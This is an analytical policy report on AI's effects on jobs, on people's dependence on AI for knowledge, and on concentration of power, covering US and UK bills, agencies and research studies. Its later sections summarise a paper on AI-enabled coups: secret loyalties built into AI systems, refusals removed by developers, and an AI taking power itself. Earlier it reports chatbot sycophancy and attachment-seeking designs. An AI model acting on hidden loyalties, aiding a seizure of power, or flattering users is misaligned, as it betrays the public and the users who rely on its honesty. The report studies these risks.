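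Members of Congress have proposed many bills on AI's effects on jobs, but none has become law. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, counted six in the year to March 2026. The best known is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. Under the bill, large firms and government agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI, and the department would publish the results, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, combines layoff disclosures with better data on AI adoption and forecasts of its effects, according to AGORA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*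 (2025).

House members introduced their own version of the Hawley-Warner bill in July 2026. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, citing the New York Times, reports that by October the Senate bill and similar ones had stalled because most Republicans follow President Trump's hands-off approach to AI. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by early August, a law on intimate images published without consent.

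Warner and the Republican Ted Budd also introduced the Workforce Transparency Act in spring 2026. It would have the Department of Labor, BLS and the Census Bureau build a public database from data that companies choose to share. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its supporters. The bill would bar agencies from drawing an "adverse inference" if a company declines to take part. Participating companies would have to anonymise and aggregate their data first. That would protect workers and trade secrets, but it would also stop researchers from matching a firm's use of AI to its payroll, which could show whether AI reduced hiring.

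A compulsory rule would produce better data than a voluntary one, but managers would still have to judge whether AI caused the job losses. The government could avoid that problem, as AIEI hopes to, by collecting facts such as which AI systems a firm uses and how many people under 25 it hires.

### What AI developers can see

AI companies can observe what people ask their models to do, which is evidence the statistics agencies lack. Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index since February 2025. It uses software to sort anonymised conversations with its Claude models by the work task they resemble, such as debugging a program or editing an article. It also separates automation, where the user hands over the whole task, from augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. In the first report, automation made up 43% of conversations. In September 2025 Anthropic examined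 use by businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software and found that automation made up 77%.

The index is useful because it arrives quickly and because a firm's yes-or-no answer to the Census Bureau can't show whether the firm has handed whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the index in their first study and found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work. They found no similar fall in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

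But the index counts conversations, not workers. If conversations about legal drafting double, paralegals may be producing more, law firms may be employing fewer paralegals, or members of the public may have started writing their own contracts. Anthropic can't tell these explanations apart without payroll records.

Each company also has data only on its own customers. If many programmers moved from Claude to a rival, coding would shrink as a share of Anthropic's data even if programmers used AI as much as before. Different products also attract different uses. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that more than 70% of messages on consumer ChatGPT plans were unrelated to work. Reports from different companies could therefore lead readers to quite different conclusions.

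A public agency keeps its definitions consistent and publishes on dates announced in advance. When it changes a question, as the Census Bureau did, it can explain the break in the series. An AI company can change its method, leave out a product or stop publishing, and it has a commercial interest in how the public sees its effect on jobs. Even Anthropic's index takes its list of tasks from the Department of Labor's O*NET database of occupations. Developers' data work best as a supplement to official statistics and would be hard to interpret if those statistics got worse.

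### The Labor Department's research hub

The Trump administration planned to combine these sources. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to lead long-term federal research into how AI affects jobs and workers, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates national income, were to help. The hub would publish recurring analyses and prepare scenarios for different levels of impact, a role very close to AIEI's.

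The hub's launch date has slipped repeatedly. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*, Sonderling, then deputy secretary, promised a launch in January. In April 2026 an official said it would come in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. In July the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page still described what the hub "will be" and gave no staff numbers, budget or findings. Between mid-June and early November the labor secretary's office published monthly statements on the jobs figures and guidance on subjects from tips to pensions, but did not announce a launch or a first report.

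As far as the public record shows, the hub is only a plan with partners. Its page lists 41 organisations that have promised to share data or insights, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Walmart and the jobs site Indeed. Anthropic isn't among them, although it signed the joint statement with AIEI in Britain. ADP is also missing, which is a pity because the dispute over young workers depends heavily on its records.

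In August Sonderling told Axios that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, and named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data. "The government does not have the data," he said, and he promised to make the findings public. He is right that the government can't see how companies use AI from day to day, but it does have wage records for nearly every private-sector job, which no technology company has. The hub could link those records to the Census Bureau's survey while it waits for its partners' data.

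The hub may also be partly a training website. GovCIO's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* quotes Sonderling describing it as a central source for shared data, the department's AI literacy framework, and legal information about using AI in hiring. The framework and the legal information could help workers and employers, but neither would show whether AI is reducing employment.

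### How far anyone in Washington owns the risk

The Department of Labor's remit gives it a better claim to responsibility for AI job losses than any other federal body has. Sonderling accepted that responsibility in February 2026, when he said that any displacement is "back on the Department of Labor", according to MeriTalk's *DOL’s Sonderling Touts AI Literacy as Key to Workforce Readiness*. But he doesn't expect much displacement. He has argued that the greatest challenge will probably be the speed of change rather than job loss, and the department has put its effort into AI literacy and apprenticeships. It may look less hard for job losses because its leader doubts they will be large. Britain's AI minister is planning for severe disruption, although he too sees no overall fall in employment yet.

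The data are better than Britain's in one respect. The Census Bureau has a large, regular survey of AI use that it can link to wage records. Staff and money are harder to judge. BLS has recently had roughly $700 million a year, more than fifty times what AIEI will get, but nearly all of it pays for existing surveys of jobs, pay and prices. In July, Sonderling told senators that his department had asked BLS to examine data on AI and the workforce. Little seems to have come of this request by October, according to The New Republic's *Just How Bad Will Trump’s New Labor Secretary Be?*.

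The two countries differ most in their duty to report. AIEI may study AI's effect on jobs and keep its findings inside government. BLS must publish employment figures but has no comparable duty to explain how much of any change is due to AI. The hub is supposed to explain that, but Sonderling's promise to publish is not binding. California's Employment Development Department will have a firmer duty to report than either the hub or AIEI, though only for one state.

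A duty to publish also gives limited protection to the official who publishes. In August 2025 Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the data. The Senate has since confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, who told senators that science rather than politics must drive the agency's decisions. But his staff know what happened to McEntarfer, and the administration, which wants AI to spread quickly, would not welcome a report attributing job losses to it.

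If such a report appeared, it would reach powerful officials who lack the right tools to respond. The labor secretary sits in the cabinet and can direct some training grants, but changes to taxes or unemployment benefits need Congress. The Federal Reserve relies on BLS figures and has its own task force looking for faster data. It could respond to weak employment by cutting interest rates, but that would do little for graduates if software now does the work they would have been hired to do in their first jobs.

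The proposals in Congress mostly target a larger and more visible shock. Under a bill that the Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced in October, unemployed people could claim benefits for 52 weeks instead of 26 once unemployment reached 8.5%, more than twice the current rate. Firms could stop recruiting juniors in every exposed occupation without pushing unemployment near that threshold, and many of the graduates affected would not qualify for benefits anyway because they would never have had a job.

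## Dependence on AI for knowledge and judgement

Graduates who never get a first job also miss the practice it would have given them. People who keep their jobs can get out of practice too if they hand enough of their work to AI. Payroll records would not show this loss, and it may go unnoticed until someone has to work without AI.

Debates about chatbots often treat three different effects as one. Persuasion means that a conversation with AI changes what someone believes or does. Emotional reliance means that someone turns to AI for comfort or company and finds it hard to stop. Epistemic dependence means that someone cannot check AI's answers or manage without them.

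Persuasion, emotional reliance and epistemic dependence can each occur without the others. A teenager may be deeply attached to a chatbot and still do her own homework, and a radiologist may dislike his software yet be unable to read a scan without it. The distinction matters because public bodies address parts of persuasion and emotional reliance, mainly to protect children and prevent acute harm, but no body is clearly responsible for epistemic dependence among adults.

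### How people lose the ability to check

A pharmacist who checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations might start using an AI model. Because the model is nearly always right, she stops working through each case and just reads its answer. With less practice, she forgets some of the rarer combinations, so she no longer notices when the model misses one of them. The model then seems more reliable than it is, and she hands over more of the work. Her trainees may never learn the rarer combinations.

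Losing a skill through heavy use of a tool isn't always harmful. Many people can no longer do long division, and society copes because calculators almost never get it wrong. Delegation is riskier when a tool makes occasional mistakes that only a skilled person would recognise.

When everyone relies on the same model, the system as a whole can also become less safe even as each person becomes more accurate, because they all make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that pharmacists each miss 5% of dangerous drug combinations, independently of one another. If a second pharmacist checks every prescription, both miss the danger in only 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). Now suppose they all rely on one model that recognises 99 out of 100 equally common combinations and always misses the last. Each pharmacist now misses only 1%, but the second misses the same combination as the first, so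 the final error rate is also 1%, four times what it was.

Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got one wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

There is already evidence that people find it hard to catch a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Institutions can also overlook a failing tool. Hospitals were already using a sepsis warning model when outside researchers tested it and found a weakness that routine use had not exposed. The model scored 0.63 on a scale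 where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Persuasion by AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Several of the researchers work at AISI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with a bot about a non-political topic.

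AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions who had researched the issues and could earn cash bonuses. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7p.

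The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell the difference, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had made things up. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, far more than anyone could verify in that time.

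When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These experiments can't show how AI persuasion affects a country. The participants were paid volunteers who gave their attention to one persuader. In an election campaign, several sides would use AI at once, and many voters would ignore all of them. Small effects could cancel out, or they could build up if people talk to the same chatbot every day.

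Evidence on ordinary use is more reassuring so far. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, people who researched political issues with AI gained about as much knowledge as people who searched the internet themselves, and their belief in misinformation fell by a similar amount. AISI notes that other studies have found otherwise. The experiment measured what people knew at the time, so it doesn't show whether they could still research a question without AI after years of asking a chatbot.

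### Emotional reliance and sycophancy

A third of the 2,028 British people in another AISI survey had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. AISI also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms of withdrawal. People who post there are probably more attached to the service than most users, so their posts are weak evidence of how common withdrawal is.

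AISI's strongest evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which reports a month-long trial with about 3,500 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", or inclined to behave like a friend. The more relationship-seeking models added about 6 percentage points to the sadness people felt when conversations ended, and nearly 3 to their reliance on the AI. Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking models.

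The AISI researcher Gausen adds in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that people sought more companionship from the AI even as they enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations lifted their mood at the time but brought no long-term benefit. A month-long study can show that a design choice causes attachment, but not what happens to friendships and families when millions of people have had an AI companion since childhood.

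Sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is relevant to all three effects. The best evidence about it comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users were losing touch with reality or giving up their own judgement. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with the user's existing beliefs rather than by inventing facts. Users often sought this agreement and built on it as the conversation continued.

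Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Even at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day (an illustrative figure) could have up to 100,000 severe cases daily. But the logs cover only one company's product, and they don't show what users did afterwards or whether their friends would have agreed with them just as readily.

Sycophancy can make dependence worse because it removes a check on the user's mistakes. Someone who suspects she is wrong and asks a chatbot may come away more certain that she is right. AISI reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is, so better user habits or design may fix some of the problem.

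### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss is a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. Four endoscopy centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies, then randomly assigned patients to an examination with or without it, The Hospitalist reported. The study covered only the examinations without AI. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

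A fall of six percentage points is large for a measure that doctors use to predict later cancers. The researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, but even highly skilled ones found fewer adenomas without AI. However, patients were randomly assigned to AI or no AI only after its introduction, so patients in the earlier and later periods may have differed. The doctors may also have been busier in the later period. Or they may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

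A Norwegian trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
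|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI, but their later rate was about the same as at the start once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors.

This is useful evidence against rapid, severe skill loss, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The inexperienced doctors also gained practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

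The rest of the evidence is also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter in a medical journal, interprets another colonoscopy study as a sign that doctors learn from the software. Sánchez regards the Polish result as a signal from a single study with a weak design, although his review doesn't include the Norwegian trial. Both main studies look for epistemic dependence by measuring how well people work when the AI is off. Neither provides much evidence about lawyers or civil servants, whose work rarely has a detection rate to measure.

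### Whether students learn less

Controlled studies of learning point more consistently to harm, although most are short. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave one group unrestricted access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A tutoring version of the AI largely prevented the loss, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

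*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers asked adults to solve fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant, which they later removed without warning. People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems. This removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, which kept more people who were bad at fractions because the AI had helped them pass.

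Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%, and the AI group was no longer significantly more likely to skip problems. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may partly reflect lower motivation. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, and some people may have lost interest once the AI was gone.

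*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, using 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to move objects on the screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. High-school students showed a similar fall, while ten-year-olds showed none. There was no such change in supervised tests, which suggests that students had not simply become faster at mathematics.

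The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70 in 100 students would otherwise have got a question right, about 64 now would. The estimate is imprecise, since the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

Rismanchian and colleagues never observed students using AI, so they inferred it from the pattern of results. A general decline in reading could also hurt performance on word problems more than on graph problems, though it would not explain why students sped up only when nobody was watching. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Even so, the study comes closer than the others to measuring a change across a population.

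Evidence about adults at work is more limited. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who had access to AI while learning an unfamiliar software library mastered less of it. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped people while they used it but detected no change in skill afterwards. Office workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues (2025) said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, though this may be a sensible saving of effort rather than a loss of ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that such results don't establish lasting skill loss.

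AI can therefore reduce what people learn, especially when they ask it for answers. Nobody has yet shown that large numbers of skilled adults have lost an ability. By the time a study could show that, it might be hard to find enough people who still have the skill and can teach it.

### Which public bodies cover what

The table shows how far six sets of public bodies or rules cover each effect.

| Body or rules | Persuasion | Emotional reliance | Epistemic dependence |
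|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Human Influence team | Yes, through experiments | Yes, through experiments and surveys | No; AISI's Societal Resilience team covers part of it |
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Partly, through media literacy | Mainly where it leads to illegal content or harm to children | Partly, through media literacy |
| Department for Education, for schools in England | Manipulation by AI products in schools | AI products in schools | Partly, for pupils |
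| Professional regulators | No | No | Mainly when an error comes to light |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Only where a company deceives consumers | Yes, mainly for children and teenagers | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Manipulation by such services | Yes, including adults | No |

AISI's Human Influence team defines its subject as deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. It published work on sycophancy in April 2026 and, in June, on whether chatbots disclose that they are AI. Gausen describes influence as AI getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. If a doctor who relies on AI slowly forgets what a polyp looks like, that doesn't fit this definition, because there was no attempt to influence her.

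The Societal Resilience team comes closer to addressing dependence, because one of its priorities is overreliance on AI in critical decisions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that widely available AI tools are "undermining learning" in schools, but education is not one of the team's four priorities. No post title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 concerns loss of skill, though AISI may have unpublished work on it or discuss it within a longer report.

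Ofcom's strongest powers come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers search engines and services where users share content. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act can apply to chatbots that search the web or let users share the characters they create. A chatbot that only interacts with one user at a time could fall outside the Act, and in February 2026 the government promised to close this gap for illegal content. The Act's main duties concern illegal material and material harmful to children, such as encouragement of suicide, so they do not cover an adult who believes every answer a chatbot gives.

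Ofcom's duty to promote media literacy covers adults. Its surveys already test some practical skills, such as spotting adverts on a page of search results. A question asking people to find the error in a chatbot's answer would fit well in the same survey. But while this duty lets Ofcom inform and educate the public, it doesn't let Ofcom order an AI company to redesign its product.

The Department for Education publishes safety standards for AI products in schools. In January 2026 it added expectations about pupils' cognitive and emotional development, including the risk that a product does their thinking for them. The standards are guidance and have little effect on a pupil who uses ChatGPT at home.

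England also has a good way to detect a decline in what pupils can do unaided. Since 2017 the exams regulator, Ofqual, has run a National Reference Test, in which a sample of pupils aged 15 and 16 answer largely the same English and mathematics questions each year. If AI weakened these skills across the country, the scores would probably fall, although the test could not show that AI was the cause. The nearest equivalent for adults, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, covers England and the United States but takes place only about once a decade. The last round began in 2022, so it provides a baseline from around the time ChatGPT appeared.

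Professional regulators tend to act on errors rather than on lost skills. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a solicitor who had relied on research his client had done with AI. Of the 45 legal cases they cited, 18 did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could be referred to their regulator or face contempt proceedings. Doctors in Britain remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, and must show every five years that they are fit to practise. They do this mainly through annual appraisals, which don't routinely test whether they can diagnose patients without software.

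The FTC opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, which matters to adults too. A California law requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to report on it every year from July 2027.

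China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went well beyond protecting children. It barred providers from making dependence a design goal and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of addiction, and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. The rules cover AI that imitates a human companion, so they would largely exclude tools without a personality that write reports or read scans.

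### Why adult dependence lacks an owner

Official bodies have focused more on children and acute harm than on adults' slow loss of skill. But age alone doesn't explain the pattern, since AISI studies adults' attachment to chatbots and China regulates it. Of all the effects, epistemic dependence is the one the bodies in the table cover least well at any age. Pupils are somewhat better protected than working adults because schools already test them.

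One reason is that sudden harms are easier to trace than slow ones, which also seems to shape AISI's priorities. A suicide has a victim and often a record of the conversation, and a court document that cites an invented case has a lawyer's signature. Another reason is that governments generally let adults decide how to use a legal product. That makes sense for someone who uses AI to write birthday messages, but less sense for a surgeon, whose patients bear a risk they did not choose.

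Aviation shows that a regulator can take responsibility for this kind of risk. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of automation was eroding their skill. Airline pilots also have to pass regular simulator checks. Aviation has advantages that most professions lack, including a clear standard of good performance and independent crash investigators, but medicine and some other professions could copy much of this approach.

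### Whether the state should monitor what people believe

A serious objection to giving any public body this job is that the state should not monitor how citizens form their beliefs. A government that measured "overreliance" on chatbots might treat unwelcome opinions as evidence of it. It could also press AI companies to hand over conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages or politics.

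Two past cases support this worry. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch reported in 2023 that a British government unit set up to counter disinformation had recorded criticism of government policy by politicians, academics and journalists. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022. After an outcry over free speech, the department paused the board within three weeks of announcing it and later closed it.

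A public body can measure how much people depend on AI for knowledge and judgement without judging their opinions or reading their private conversations. It can test whether pupils can solve an equation without AI, whether doctors can find a polyp without it, and whether a benefits office can process claims during an outage. These tasks have right answers that don't depend on who is in government. The body could also publish how often professionals catch errors that testers have planted in an AI's output.

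This reply works less well for persuasion. Someone has to ask people about their political views to find out whether chatbots are making a country's views more alike. Researchers can do this with consenting volunteers, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but there is a strong case for keeping such work independent of ministers. Even a test of political knowledge requires someone to decide which disputed claims count as facts.

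To measure how well doctors work without AI, a hospital has to switch it off for some patients, who then lose its benefit. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Hospitals could instead test doctors on recorded procedures, much as airlines use simulators, though doctors may concentrate harder in a test than at the end of a long shift.

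## Concentration of economic and political power

People who can't manage without AI also depend on whoever supplies it. If a hospital's doctors can no longer read scans unaided, the hospital has little choice when the supplier doubles its price. Power concentration can take several forms:

- market power, the ability to raise prices, worsen terms or shut out rivals without losing much business
- influence over government, the ability to shape laws, contracts and enforcement
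- command of the most capable systems, meaning control over what the strongest models do and who may use them

Market power, political influence and control of the most capable AI systems don't always go together. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has market power and political influence without owning the best chatbot. A laboratory with an unreleased model might have few customers and still control the most capable system in the world. Competition authorities watch market power closely, but no public body has a comparable responsibility for the other two.

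### How companies gain market power and political influence

A developer has to pay most of the cost of a new model before earning anything from it. As an invented example, suppose training costs £5 billion. A company with 100 million customers has to recover £50 from each, while a rival with 10 million has to recover £500. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either will attract more customers. Producing each answer also costs money, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

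A company can also gain power by owning something its rivals need, such as chips, cloud computing or a way to reach users. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA feared that these companies could restrict rivals' access to essential inputs or steer customers towards their own products.

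AI companies have some unusual advantages in lobbying. They know more about the technology than the officials who seek their advice, and governments that see AI as a contest with China hesitate to weaken their own leading companies. By December 2025, lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had helped to reverse a US ban on chip sales to China, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Customers with headquarters in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2026, or about 8%.

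Influence over enforcement is harder to prove. The New York Times' *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company buying Nvidia's chips, moved to the Justice Department after a top Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The order of events doesn't prove that the contact caused the move.

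Governments also have power over AI companies. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. People may disagree about whether a company should be able to refuse such uses or an elected government should be able to overrule it, but either way a handful of people were deciding how the state may use a powerful technology.

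### The argument that AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme outcome, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize control of a country. Its summary points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do these people's work, their refusal would no longer stop anyone from seizing power.

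Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go along with it is about one in a thousand (0.5 to the tenth power). If AI replaces eight of them, the chance that the remaining two both go along is one in four. Real commanders watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

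Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with future systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They describe three routes to a coup:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into AI systems, which the government or armed forces then adopt without detecting it.
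- Senior people in an AI company or government keep superhuman abilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

Established democracies would not be immune, in their view. A government might also listen less to its citizens because it needed their labour less, but this loss of oversight would be gradual and would not require a plot.

### Objections to the coup argument

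One objection is that the argument assumes too much about both the technology and its users. A plotter would still need weapons, fuel and maintenance crews, and generals have good reason to reject systems that only one person controls. This makes a sudden coup by a company's chief executive hard to imagine today. But the objection would be weaker in a future where armies had already automated much of their work for fear of falling behind a rival.

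Another protection is that the defenders would have AI too. If several companies and agencies had systems of similar quality, they could use them to uncover a plot. But this depends on nobody getting far ahead. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a developer could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one before others noticed.

AI systems might also refuse to take part. Developers train models to decline illegal requests, and threats could be less effective against a well-trained model than against a frightened officer. But the people who train a model can weaken or remove its refusals, as developers already do for some government tests.

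Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* compare a human takeover with a takeover by AI itself. If a person used AI to seize a country and the AI then obeyed that person, this would at least be evidence that people could control such systems. One commenter replied that the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it, so the attempt would also make it easier for the AI to take power itself.

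The hardest objection to answer is that some of the proposed remedies create risks of their own. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their best systems with several stakeholders and that governments increase their oversight of frontier projects. But sharing a dangerous system gives more people the chance to misuse it, and stronger government oversight gives more power to heads of state, whom Davidson and colleagues count among the most likely plotters. Some of their other proposals avoid these problems, such as auditing models for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

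Nobody can reliably estimate how likely such a coup is. The argument is more convincing as a reason to take precautions that would be useful anyway, such as having a second supplier, than as a forecast.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can use a very capable model without selling it, and many laws apply only once a product reaches the market. The EU AI Act is ambiguous about whether it covers such models. Its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same passage, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company with a powerful internal model could therefore dispute the AI Office's authority over it.

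California deals with internal use more directly. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and financial damage, so an assessment could leave out a bloodless seizure of power.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart can test some models before release, if the developer agrees. But to judge who controls a model, they would need to know who inside the company can change the model's training, remove its safeguards or give it secret instructions.

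### How authorities measure concentration

Competition officials often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. For four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the sum is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large companies more weight. If the two smallest companies merge, their combined 30% share contributes 900 instead of 500, and the index rises to 3,400. A merger always raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

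The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100, and this merger would meet that test. The companies could still argue that new rivals can enter easily, or that together they would compete better with the market leader. They could also dispute how officials define the market. If officials counted all business software instead of only chatbots, a share of 40% might shrink to 4%.

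The index is most useful for judging mergers between direct competitors. Nvidia sells chips, while Hugging Face, which it has agreed to buy, runs a website where developers share AI models. If officials treated these as separate markets, the purchase would not change the index in either one, however much it strengthened Nvidia.

In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking, the hotel website, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. The court held that even an increase in market share "limited to a few tenths of a per cent" can matter, according to *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026). Booking had 60 to 70% of the market for online hotel agencies. If a company with 65% gained another 0.3 points by buying a small rival, the concentration index would rise by only 39 (2 × 65 × 0.3). Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines,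 a rise below 150 is unlikely to cause concern in a highly concentrated market, except in special circumstances.

Market shares also say nothing about some kinds of power:

- An unreleased model has no sales, so it adds nothing to its owner's share.
- A tax office might run entirely on software from the company with 10% of the market. The index would still be 3,000, although the office would in practice face a monopoly.
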